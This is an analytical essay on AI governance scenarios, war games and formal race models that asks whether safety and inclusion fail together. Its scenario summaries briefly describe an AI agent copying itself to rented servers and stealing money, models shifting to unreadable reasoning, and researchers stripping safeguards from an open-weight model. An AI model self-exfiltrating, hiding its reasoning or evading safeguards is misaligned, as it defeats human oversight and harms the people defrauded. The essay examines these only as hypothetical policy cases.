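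In July 2028 China proposes that both countries pause military AI and ties the offer to its actions around Taiwan. The United States refuses because nobody could verify a pause, and the two endings follow from this refusal. In Hot War, Chinese troops land on Taiwan a month later. Commanders have automated so much that retaliation starts within seconds, and Taiwan's leading chip factories explode. China strikes data centres in the United States, which warns that it will treat another attack on them as a nuclear first strike.

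In Multipolar World, China blockades Taiwan and threatens to use nuclear weapons. The United States backs down enough to reach a deal, and both sides pause some of their military AI. The EU and several neutral countries set up a monitoring body that stations auditors in data centres and chip factories, but nobody is sure that the auditors cannot be bribed or deceived. Governments also restrict commercial AI severely, because it has become hard to distinguish training a weapon from serving customers.

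Hot War fails on both safety and inclusion, and secrecy is the main cause of both failures. Once a government treats frontier AI as a military secret, outside experts can no longer check it and the public can no longer use it. Foreign companies and universities that had built on Chinese open-weight models stop getting new ones. Verification is the first safeguard to be lost, and without it each side has to plan for the worst the other might be doing. People in Taiwan suffer first. Poorer countries are barely mentioned, apart from a remark that the early gains from AI go to software, finance and a few advanced economies.

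Multipolar World is harder to place on the OECD's grid. It has some safety, because the auditors and mutual fear prevent war for the time being. More governments have a say than in Hot War, since the EU becomes a third power and neutral countries help found the monitoring body. But most people get little use out of the best AI and have no say over it. The scenario is closest to safety at the expense of inclusion, with serious doubt about how long the safety will last.

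### From half a success to the worst case

Two of the other endings are more useful for understanding why safety and inclusion might fail together, because in each, governments or companies first achieve either safety or inclusion.

In the Diplomacy scenario, an American AI agent copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000 before anyone notices. This alarms governments, and the United States and China agree to stop companies releasing more capable models to the public, while research continues inside the laboratories. In the ending called Unstable Pause, the measure backfires because safety institutes elsewhere and university researchers can no longer get the models they are supposed to make safe. They test their ideas on older, weaker systems, which may not be capable enough to deceive anyone. Meanwhile, the leading systems stop reasoning in readable text, which makes them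 harder to inspect. By 2031 both governments are loosening the pause in order to compete. Exclusion comes first here and helps cause the failure of safety, a stronger link than in the British Take-Off, where closing the models did nothing about the main danger.

By contrast, in Decentralised Mayhem, the darker ending of Plateau, OmniAI releases a powerful open-weight model with safeguards against tampering. People everywhere can use it, and European governments value it for public services. In December 2027 a group of researchers removes the safeguards, and hackers then overwhelm small companies and local governments with automated attacks. The United States, the EU and China ban the publication of large models. The ban cuts off access to future open models, but criminals keep the old one because copies already in circulation cannot be recalled. Small businesses end up paying the makers of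 closed models for protection.

Licensed Utopia, the better outcome of Diplomacy, depends on researchers learning to detect deception in AI systems and dozens of countries signing a treaty that licenses the companies at the frontier. The companies pay a 25% tax, which the treaty divides among member states according to population and development needs. Some countries stay outside the treaty, and one of them tries to steal a model. Members get money and a vote, but the ability to build the best AI stays with a few licensed companies.

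### Extinction and climate

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California name four routes to catastrophe: people lose control of AI, malicious actors misuse it, great powers go to war, or an authoritarian regime uses AI to make its rule permanent. They compare four responses. Governments could continue to regulate lightly, the United States could run a national project to get ahead of everyone else, rival states could hold one another back through sabotage, or countries could build an international "off switch" and eventually halt frontier development. They consider the risk unacceptable in all but the last.

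The four dangers do not include lack of access to AI. Permanent authoritarian rule comes closest, since people living under it would have no voice, but that is the most extreme form of exclusion. A country outside the race could avoid all four catastrophes and still have no AI suited to its languages and no say in making the rules. An international halt would protect its people from extinction, but it would also freeze the current distribution of AI capacity unless the agreement provided for sharing existing systems.

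Climate change is missing from most of these stories too. OwnYourAI's *Four visions on the future of global governance, AI, and climate change* summarises an article in the journal *AI & Society* that offers four scenarios for 2045 in which governance, AI and climate change affect one another. Silicon Blackmail is a small example of AI's effect on governance, since AI weakens the institutions that were meant to control it. The later date matters because by 2045 a country shut out of AI in the 2020s would also have been shut out of whatever help AI gave in adapting to a warmer climate.

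### The case that rivalry makes the world safer

Nearly all of these authors treat rivalry between the United States and China as a cause of danger. African Futures and Innovation, a programme of the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa, partly disagrees. Its worst-case scenario, World@War, runs to 2050 and consists of a series of wars, perhaps starting in the Middle East. Military spending and inequality rise, while income per head and progress against poverty in Africa stagnate or decline. It is one of the few scenarios that measure a failure of world order by what happens to poorer people. The programme admits that World@War does not take proper account of AI that escapes human control.

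*Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, a 2026 article from African Futures and Innovation, argues that no global rules on AI will hold unless both the United States and China accept them. It draws a comparison with nuclear weapons, which were used in war only while a single country had them. When the Soviet Union caught up, the fear of mutual destruction prevented their use, and the two powers went on to build a system of treaties and inspections. The article puts China about seven months behind the United States in AI, or 2.7% in model performance, and regards this as near parity. It presents the narrow gap as good news because neither side can expect to win and both have a reason to negotiate.

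The nuclear history supports this less well than it seems to, because much of the system of nuclear controls came before parity. The International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1968. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Both sides held back because each could still do terrible damage after being attacked, which does not require equal arsenals.

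AI may lack the ability to strike back that nuclear deterrence depends on. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published the argument that if the first country to build AI as capable as people across the board gains a lasting advantage, the loser cannot strike back. Each side then has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other does. This argument assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. If advantages in AI are small or temporary, the case for a desperate rush weakens, and so does the comparison with nuclear deterrence.

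Near parity also precedes disaster in Arms Race. The Centre for Future Generations built the scenario around a marginal American lead because it expected a close race to be volatile. As fiction, the scenario cannot refute the African article's argument, but it includes a problem the article passes over. Both governments may want a deal and still fail to reach one because neither can check what the other is doing. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (Capri, 2026) describes military AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off showing restraint but each goes ahead for fear of the other. Parity alone does not solve that problem. Formal models suggest that the effect of parity depends on how hostile the rivals are, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that shared risk can fall when a laggard catches up with a bitter enemy.

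The headline overstates the article's argument, which is that parity is probably a precondition for governance, and that effective governance may still come only after a major crisis, when it could be too late. This weaker claim is reasonable, because two powers that both fear losing may negotiate, whereas a country with a secure lead has less reason to.

The same article calls for an end to open-weight frontier models, because terrorists could adapt them and nobody could switch them off. Whoever controls a closed model can switch it off, but in Silicon Blackmail the companies use that power against Europe. African governments would have less bargaining power than Brussels if a foreign company threatened to cut them off. African Futures and Innovation acknowledges that openness widens access and that private control needs much stronger accountability. But if governments banned open models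 before securing that accountability, African countries would lose capacity without any guarantee of greater safety.

An agreement between two powers could make the world safer while leaving everyone else without a voice. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge, describing AI as a two-country race hides what other countries are already doing. Its researchers analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and describe a different system of rules taking shape, built around domestic solutions to shared problems. The analysis is evidence of activity, but it does not establish whether those rules can bind an American or Chinese company.

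### Strategy games

In a strategy game, players make some of the decisions that the author would make in a written scenario, so they can surprise the game's designers. The best-known example is Intelligence Rising, which researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University designed to let decision-makers test their assumptions. It has had five versions, including an online role-play and an educational board game, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of CSER, the Cambridge centre where the project began.

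Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a game that usually has four teams. Some play governments, such as the United States and China, and others play companies, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. Players sit around a table and make decisions, using cards and dice, for four or five hours. The designers tried hard to make a short version but found that it did not work well. They prefer to run the game in person because online players tend to lose focus and answer their email.

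*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) is based on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. In most games the companies began to race. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in their own decisions. Governments that thought they were losing sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that international cooperation is crucial for limiting catastrophic risks.

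The account of the 43 games describes common bad endings without counting them, so the share that ended in disaster is unknown. Even an exact figure should be interpreted cautiously, because the games were not independent. They had the same designers, similar rules, and players who had chosen to spend an afternoon on the risks of AI. Repeating a game many times reliably shows which outcomes it produces, but not whether governments would act the same way.

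Several features of the game push it toward a race. The teams are competitors from the start, and they know that very powerful AI is within reach. Players don't answer to voters or shareholders, and losing has no real consequences. Exclusion depends even more on the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that states and companies without AI capacity hardly affected the course of play, and the usual four teams include none of them. Because the game is built on the assumption that most countries do not matter, its results cannot be used as evidence that they will not. The game might go differently if teams represented Kenya and Brazil and held minerals, data or votes in an international body.

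The designers are open about their biases. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like members of the Trump administration to play, so that they see the need for some coordination. He also said that the game's race conditions are very sensitive to who holds power in the United States. Axios reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition, which goes too far. The games do show that sensible people, given these roles and incentives, find it hard to stop racing. The company teams also neglected safety without being instructed to.

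RAND, an American research organisation, runs shorter exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that each presents a crisis that is also a sign of deeper change, and that a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion. Girven, a member of the team, counts 52 two-hour sessions on nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total, which works out at about 13 players a session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

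RAND ran the game Robot Insurgency four times. Players form a committee of the US National Security Council and recommend how their government should respond (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). In Viral Uplift, somebody accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, and a pandemic follows (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential*). That game had ten sessions with 119 officials, analysts and other experts.

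Each session begins after something has gone wrong, so it makes little sense to count how many ended badly. The pandemic in Viral Uplift is scripted, so ten sessions add no evidence that it could happen. They can show which measures officials would try first, which information they lack and where their plans conflict. The sessions are also of limited use for studying inclusion, because the committee's task is to advise Washington, even though a global pandemic would hurt people in every country. Players may decide to help other countries, but none of them is assigned to represent those countries.

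### Whose futures these are

Placed side by side, the exercises differ most in who gets hurt.

| Exercise | Source | What fails | By what route | Who suffers most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Blackmail | Özcan and colleagues | Accountability, capacity, and either voice or use | Governments depend on a few companies that threaten to leave | European users and businesses, and workers whom AI replaces |
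| Hot War | Özcan and colleagues | Prevention, accountability and access | Secrecy, no verification, automated retaliation | People in Taiwan, then anyone near a target |
| Unstable Pause | Özcan and colleagues | Access, then prevention | Outside researchers cannot test the closed models | The public, and safety researchers abroad |
| Decentralised Mayhem | Özcan and colleagues | Prevention, then access | Users strip the safeguards from an open model, and governments ban later ones | Small businesses and local governments |
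| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | Barnett and Scher | Prevention, and voice under permanent authoritarian rule | Loss of control, misuse, war or lock-in | Humanity as a whole |
| World@War | African Futures and Innovation | International order and development | Successive wars and military spending | Poorer people in Africa |
| Intelligence Rising | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Prevention, with most countries left out by design | Companies race, and governments that fall behind may use force | Depends on the game |
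| Viral Uplift | Shenk and colleagues | Prevention | Accidental release of a virus made with AI | People everywhere, seen from Washington |

The think tank in Brussels focuses on Europe, the African programme on Africa, and the American exercises on the choices facing the US government. This need not make any of them wrong, but it fits a more general criticism. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares the hopes, criticisms of society, views of science and technology, and beliefs about human control over AI risks expressed in manifesto-style texts about AI. It finds that these narratives carry different assumptions about risk, which can enter policy and narrow the alternatives that governments consider. It recommends less speculation and more pragmatic regulation. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* similarly connects speculative scenarios with public anxiety and reactive governance.

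The criticism fits some of these exercises better than others. A game with only rival roles teaches its players to see AI as a contest, and a minister who has played it may then think less about schools, languages or electricity. Similarly, a set of scenarios that omits benign open-weight futures may make bans look more natural than they are. But manifestos try to persuade people of one future, while the Brussels scenarios give every path two endings, which in most cases depend on what governments, companies or researchers manage to do. This is nearly the opposite of the determinism that *The Stories We Govern By* criticizes.

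The Centre for Future Generations also concedes the main point, that judgements of what is plausible and relevant vary with a person's perspective, which limits how objective any such selection can be. It responded by challenging its own assumptions in structured discussions, bringing in outside experts and publishing the method. These steps cannot remove the team's values, particularly when the experts come from a fairly small circle, but publishing the method lets others find those values and change them. Anyone who thinks the team was wrong to drop powerful open-weight models without mass misuse can put that combination back among the 512 and write the missing scenario. The critics' preference for pragmatism is also a value, and it has a drawback if the danger turns out to be one that no regulator has yet had to deal with.

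## Models of why safety and inclusion might fail together

Like scenario writers and game designers, people who build formal models decide in advance much of what can happen. But they have to state every assumption and calculate the result from those assumptions, so a reader who dislikes the result can look for the assumption behind it. The OECD's grid does not explain what could damage safety and inclusion at once, and formal models are therefore a good place to look for such a cause.

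### A race in which caution costs speed

The best-known model of an AI race is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

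A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, so it does not mind who wins when e = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams are then in the same position. In a symmetric equilibrium, where they all choose the same s and none can gain by changing it, each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it, and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

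se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(ne).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so if μ is at least as large as ne, every team takes full precautions. This is also the solution that Armstrong and colleagues publish. With μ = 1, it gives these results:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

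In this model, halving the enmity between two bitter rivals removes the danger, while adding two more bitter rivals raises it from 50% to 75%. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so the risks it takes are less likely to matter, but it gains the same advantage from cutting corners. For a given μ, the danger depends only on the number of teams (n) multiplied by their enmity (e), so four teams with half the enmity are exactly as dangerous as two with the full amount. The percentages are illustrative, since nobody knows the real values of μ and e.

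### Sharing the benefits and spreading the capacity

Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss inclusion, so applying their model to it is a matter of interpretation. Enmity (e) depends partly on what the losers can expect. Inclusion in use lowers e and raises safety, because a country has less to fear from losing if a rival's victory would still bring it cheap medicines, tax revenue or guaranteed access to the winner's AI. Voice probably has the same effect, because a country with some say over the winner's AI also has less to fear. Inclusion in capacity lowers safety, because n rises as more countries become able to build frontier models.

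On this reading, enmity between teams causes both safety and inclusion to fail. When the winner keeps everything, the losers are excluded, and the fear of exclusion leads every team to cut corners on safety. Both can therefore fail without any government having to choose between them. Reducing enmity can also limit the damage when capacity spreads. If the number of teams doubles, halving enmity keeps safety at the same level.

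The interpretation depends on several assumptions. The promise to share must be credible during the race, although a winner with overwhelming power could break it. The newcomers must have a real chance of winning, because the model gives all teams the same range of capability. A country that adapts an existing AI system to its own languages gains capacity without adding a team to the race, so poorer countries could gain much of the capacity they need without reducing safety. Finally, sharing benefits must reduce enmity, which it may not do if rivals fear conquest more than poverty.

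*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) separates two sources of enmity. States may already be rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that losing the race would endanger them. The paper suggests that the United States would have accepted less risk in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. Economic sharing might do little to reduce enmity from either source.

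Another limit is that only the teams in the race have enmity in the model, so sharing benefits with a country that has no frontier developer does not change e. The United States and China would have a reason to share with each other but not with Malawi. The case for including the poorest countries has to rest on fairness or on some other way that excluding them causes harm.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, examines a bargain that could reduce both the number of racers and what the losers stand to lose. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous technology. The paper's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered help with civilian nuclear power to states that gave up nuclear weapons. Sharing technology can work where paying the laggard cannot. A laggard that receives a single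 large payment can keep the money and continue racing. Regular payments fail because the leader no longer needs to pay once it is far enough ahead, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard able to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its promise.

In this model, a bargain is sometimes possible even if neither side can fully check the other. But when the rewards for winning are high, a bargain requires that the gap between the two be neither too small nor too large. A country too far behind cannot threaten to race, so it cannot make the leader offer anything.

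Helping a laggard catch up completely is riskier. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader refrains from using a risky technology unless it catches up. Aid that closes the gap could therefore remove a reason for restraint. Between bitter enemies, however, catching up can reduce the risk they share.

### Information and luck

The formula s = μ/(ne) holds only if the teams know nothing about their capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With two teams and μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

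| Enmity (e) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is more dangerous in both rows when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to move faster, and when capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival skimps on safety to stay ahead. The zero in the earlier table therefore depends on teams not knowing how strong they are, and reducing enmity helps much less once they do.

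Private information can also reverse the effect of adding teams, so that spreading capacity improves safety. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, skill matters far more than recklessness, and going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

These results weaken the case for making AI companies more transparent, but they assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race between two states in which luck also matters. Their decisiveness parameter, m, sets how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. At m = 0, each state is equally likely to win, and as m grows without limit, the race becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues describe. In most cases, higher decisiveness means more danger, because cutting corners more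 reliably helps a state win.

Luck also changes the effect of transparency. When Emery-Xu and colleagues set μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous beyond that. States compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. Secrecy can intensify a race, as it did in the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and discovered that the Soviet Union had four. But openness can also start a race, as the launch of Sputnik did in 1957. If the theory is right, sharing information about capabilities is most useful early on, when nobody knows which research will succeed, and most dangerous near the end of the race.

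Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser runs risky tests of its own, a change that matters more for inclusion. If the two states contribute equally to the risk, enmity is at its maximum and nobody knows anyone's capability, safety in a fully decisive race with μ = 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Each state bears all of the lost speed from its own caution but receives only part of the benefit. Many real AI risks are like this, because a company can release a dangerous product without winning a race.

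### Imitation and restraint

In the models so far, each team works out its best choice. In evolutionary models, teams instead copy whichever behaviour has been most successful. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to a race with many rounds. Careful teams spend resources on precautions. Reckless teams save those resources and work v times as fast, but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains.

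In a short race where the final prize far outweighs earnings along the way, developers as a group do better by being careful if the risk of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/v, where v is the speed of reckless teams relative to careful ones. But careful behaviour spreads by itself only if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3v). If reckless teams work 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where recklessness spreads although everyone in the race would be better off without it. With five teams instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a single reckless team is enough to win the prize.

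The evolutionary model therefore agrees with the basic race model that having more developers is usually worse for safety. It differs on regulation, because below 33%, forcing everyone to be careful would reduce the total benefit. In a long race, where regular earnings matter more than a distant prize, careful behaviour tends to win without help, and if the risk is low, regulators may even need to encourage speed. A government that applied strict rules to everything could thus delay useful products for people still waiting for access, without preventing much harm.

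Stafford and Trager object that such models leave out strategic choice and rely on natural selection to weed out unsafe developers, whereas in their own model failures also hurt the other players. Han and colleagues tested a version in which careful rivals also lose some of their gains in a disaster, and the two thresholds for a short race did not change. Neither version counts harm to people outside the race. "Better off" here refers to developers, so a world could be well outside the dilemma zone and still be bad for everyone else.

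Two recent models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh give more reason to hope that developers will restrain themselves. The later one, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), describes two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. When AI capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, the only stable outcome among the strategies Fudenberg and Koh mainly study is "pacing", in which the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

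The firms in this model care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also took account of losses to society. This suggests another link between safety and inclusion. Liability rules, or a real say for the people at risk, would make developers weigh harm to others as well as to themselves. Without either, developers ignore harm to others and race under a wider range of conditions.

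*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a similar case for governments, which choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. The model's "winner's advantage" variable, which runs from 0 to 1, has much the same role as enmity. Stopping becomes harder as the winner takes more. Experiments can test whether people behave as these models predict, and the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) states one result.

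### Routes that do not need a race

Safety and inclusion could also fail together without a race to be first. A government that had no part in writing a rule lacks one of the usual reasons for keeping an agreement, which is that it bargained for something in return. It may still obey the rule because it agrees with it, fears penalties or wants its companies to sell abroad. But if the rules forbid certain training runs, a country with cheap electricity and large data centres that was left out of the talks could earn money by hosting them.

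This route requires the excluded country to have something to withhold. A country with no data centres cannot host a forbidden training run, however much it resents the rules. A country with computing capacity but no say in the rules is therefore more dangerous than one with neither, at least for agreements about frontier models. This weakens the hope that safety will give powerful states a reason to include everyone.

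*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) supports the idea that consent matters. In its evolutionary model, teams can act independently or make a binding promise to act safely, with penalties for breaking it. In a short race, this arrangement leads to good outcomes in all the cases considered, while punishing all risk-taking can do harm. The participants are developers, so extending the result to states is a guess. The arrangement also requires someone who can detect and punish broken promises.

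Many states cannot investigate violations because they lack the technical staff or the legal power. If 19 countries would each catch 90% of violations and a twentieth would catch none, the average detection rate would be about 86%, but an offender who can choose where to operate will move to the twentieth. People there are then exposed to harm that their government cannot investigate, and people elsewhere are exposed to any harm that crosses the border. The lack of capacity is a failure of inclusion that directly causes the failure of safety.

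This argument applies better to scams, faulty products and misuse of existing models than to frontier training, which needs large sites that are hard to hide and that few countries have. Other states could also lend inspectors or share test results, so a poorer country needs someone competent to consult rather than a complete AI safety institute of its own.

Competing blocs could cause safety and inclusion to fail together even if each had plenty of experts. For example, one bloc might certify models by testing what they can do, while another certifies the developer's procedures, and neither accepts the other's certificates. A small country that buys AI from both would have to understand two systems or choose a side, and would have little influence over either. Incidents would be harder to compare across blocs, and each bloc might suspect the other of certifying dangerous models.

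Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), shows why such suspicion matters. Two firms would each like to stop if the other stops, but each learns of the other's decision only after a delay and suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. Incompatible standards could lengthen the delay and reduce trust. Faster detection does not always help, though, because at intermediate trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

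Standards that differ between blocs can still be strong. A company may apply the strictest rules everywhere because one product is cheaper to make than two, and a second standard can reveal mistakes in the first. The danger arises when blocs cannot interpret each other's evidence, which they could fix without adopting identical laws.

Short-sighted policy can lead to failure gradually. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes governments that use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to help allocate money and attention. In this model, visible emergencies draw both away from slower dangers. Officials who work on prevention leave or move to crisis teams, so the government becomes less able to question the AI's recommendations and delegates more to it. The values built into the systems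 then become hard to change. Voters and their representatives lose control of the decisions that matter, even though elections continue.

Sahoo assumes that delegation can erode a government's decision-making capacity by up to 8% a year and that disuse erodes it by another 9%. A government that delegates fully and leaves its capacity idle loses 17% of it a year, and half of it in less than four years. In Sahoo's simulations, a government that does nothing passes the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Procedures for challenging AI decisions and rules that reserve attention for important problems together delay this to between 25 and 35 years according to the main text, or about 25 years according to a chart.

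These dates deserve little weight because the decline behind them is mostly an assumption. Sahoo takes the erosion rates from research on organisations and human skills, such as studies of outsourcing, and applies them to governments that do not yet exist. In the published equation, capacity can stay level or fall but never rise, so hiring and training cannot restore it. The mechanism is still useful. A ministry that no longer understands a system can neither correct its errors nor carry out the public's wishes, which threatens accountability and voice at the same time.

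Sahoo does not compare rich and poor countries. A government with few specialists would start closer to the threshold, but the equation suggests that greater initial capacity would delay the decline only briefly. Under full delegation and disuse, a ministry with twice the capacity of another would reach the same low point less than four years later.

### The case for a trade-off

The OECD's grid suggests the opposing view, that safety and inclusion are usually alternatives and the worst case should therefore be rare. Several models support this. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms increases overall speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. Above a critical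 market size, firms race even though they can expect to lose by reaching AGI.

Inequality may also make developers easier to regulate. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the evolutionary race on different networks. When all developers have similar numbers of connections, the results are almost the same as in the original model. When a few have many connections and most have few, unsafe behaviour becomes less common under almost all the conditions tested. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators could take advantage of inequality among firms and nations by concentrating on a small, influential minority.

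These are serious arguments for keeping the number of frontier developers small, but weaker ones for excluding everyone else. Cimpeanu and colleagues study inequality in developers' connections to one another, not farmers' access to AI or parliaments' influence over its rules. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that adding a cautious public developer can improve matters in some circumstances, so the kind of entrant matters as well as the number of firms. The original race model assumes that a lone developer is safe because it has nobody to beat and always knows how to be careful, but real companies without competitors can still be careless or mistaken.

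Open-weight release is the strongest practical example of a trade-off between safety and inclusion. It improves both use and capacity, but it also gives criminals a model whose safeguards they can remove and which nobody can recall, as in Decentralised Mayhem. If developers stopped releasing such models, criminals would lose a tool, but so would universities, small companies and governments with little money.

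The effect of open weights is less clear in the race model. A release raises n only if it helps new teams reach the frontier, and a model a few months out of date may not be enough. A release could also lower e, because losing matters less if the winner's methods soon become available to everyone. But the race model omits misuse by people outside the race, so a favourable result would not prove that a release is safe.

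Open release can also fail to achieve either safety or inclusion. A criminal group needs one capable person and some rented computers to misuse a model, while a health service needs reliable electricity, local data, trained staff and money for years of maintenance to benefit from it. Where those are missing, the harm from a release may arrive well before the benefits. The idea of a trade-off between safety and inclusion assumes that openness delivers inclusion, but for the poorest countries that depends on investments that a model's developer does not make.

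Restricting access, by contrast, can improve safety while reducing inclusion. A developer may offer its strongest model only to approved customers, or keep it for internal use. Delaying wider release by even a few months could give companies time to repair software flaws that the model can find. People without access would lose the use of the model in the meantime, but they would also be safer.

The gain is smaller if the danger lies inside the company, as in Take-Off. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Restricting access tends to widen the gap between a company's capabilities and what others can see of them. Foreign testers could reduce that gap without a public release, but only if the company and its government gave them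 access.

The race formula can test whether a restriction makes the race safer. Suppose that three teams compete with μ = 1 and enmity e = 0.5, which gives a safety level of 0.67. Governments then shut down one team, and each of the other two stops selling its AI to its rival's country. If enmity rises only to 0.6, safety improves to 0.83, so the restriction reduces inclusion but increases safety. If losing now means being cut off completely and enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.5. Fewer countries can then build or use the best AI, and the race is more dangerous than before. In this example, the restriction improves safety only if enmity stays below 0.75.

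## Laboratory experiments and earlier global agreements

Formal models cannot show whether people or governments behave as the models assume. Economists have tested some of these assumptions in the laboratory by giving groups real money, threatening to take it away, and counting how many groups paid enough to keep it. Governments have faced similar problems with resistant bacteria, the thinning ozone layer and nuclear weapons, which threatened rich and poor countries alike. In each case, governments had to settle who would hold back and who would get access.

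### Paying to avert a disaster

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the standard experiment in 2008, with climate change in mind. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, the players keep their remaining money. If it holds less, they lose all their remaining money with a probability they know from the start. Economists call this a threshold public-goods game, because the protection covers everyone, including those who paid nothing, but exists only if the total reaches a threshold.

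If every player pays a fair share of €20, each keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €4 when the chance of disaster is 90%, €20 when it is 50%, and €36 when it is 10%. Milinski's team ran ten groups at each level of risk. Five groups reached the target at 90%, one at 50% and none at 10%.

The result at 10% is sensible, since paying would have cost more than it saved. The result at 90% is more troubling, because half the groups still failed even though paying was worth five times as much as gambling. The experiment had no unequal wealth or hostile governments that could explain these failures.

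The 10% result does not apply directly to AI, because people can tolerate a 10% chance of losing €40 but not a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills millions. The tendency to contribute according to perceived risk probably does apply, and governments disagree about how dangerous AI is.

### When some players are richer

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) added inequality to the game. Their 240 students played in groups of six with the same €120 target and a 50% risk of losing everything if they missed it. A computer made the first three rounds of payments. In half of the groups, it took a total of €6 from each player. In the other half, it took €12 each from three players and nothing from the other three, leaving the "rich" with €40 and the "poor" with €28. Among groups that could not communicate, five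 of the ten equal groups reached the target, compared with two of the ten unequal groups.

That gap is weak evidence that inequality made groups less likely to succeed. If the seven successes had fallen at random among the twenty groups, the unequal groups would have had two or fewer about 17% of the time.

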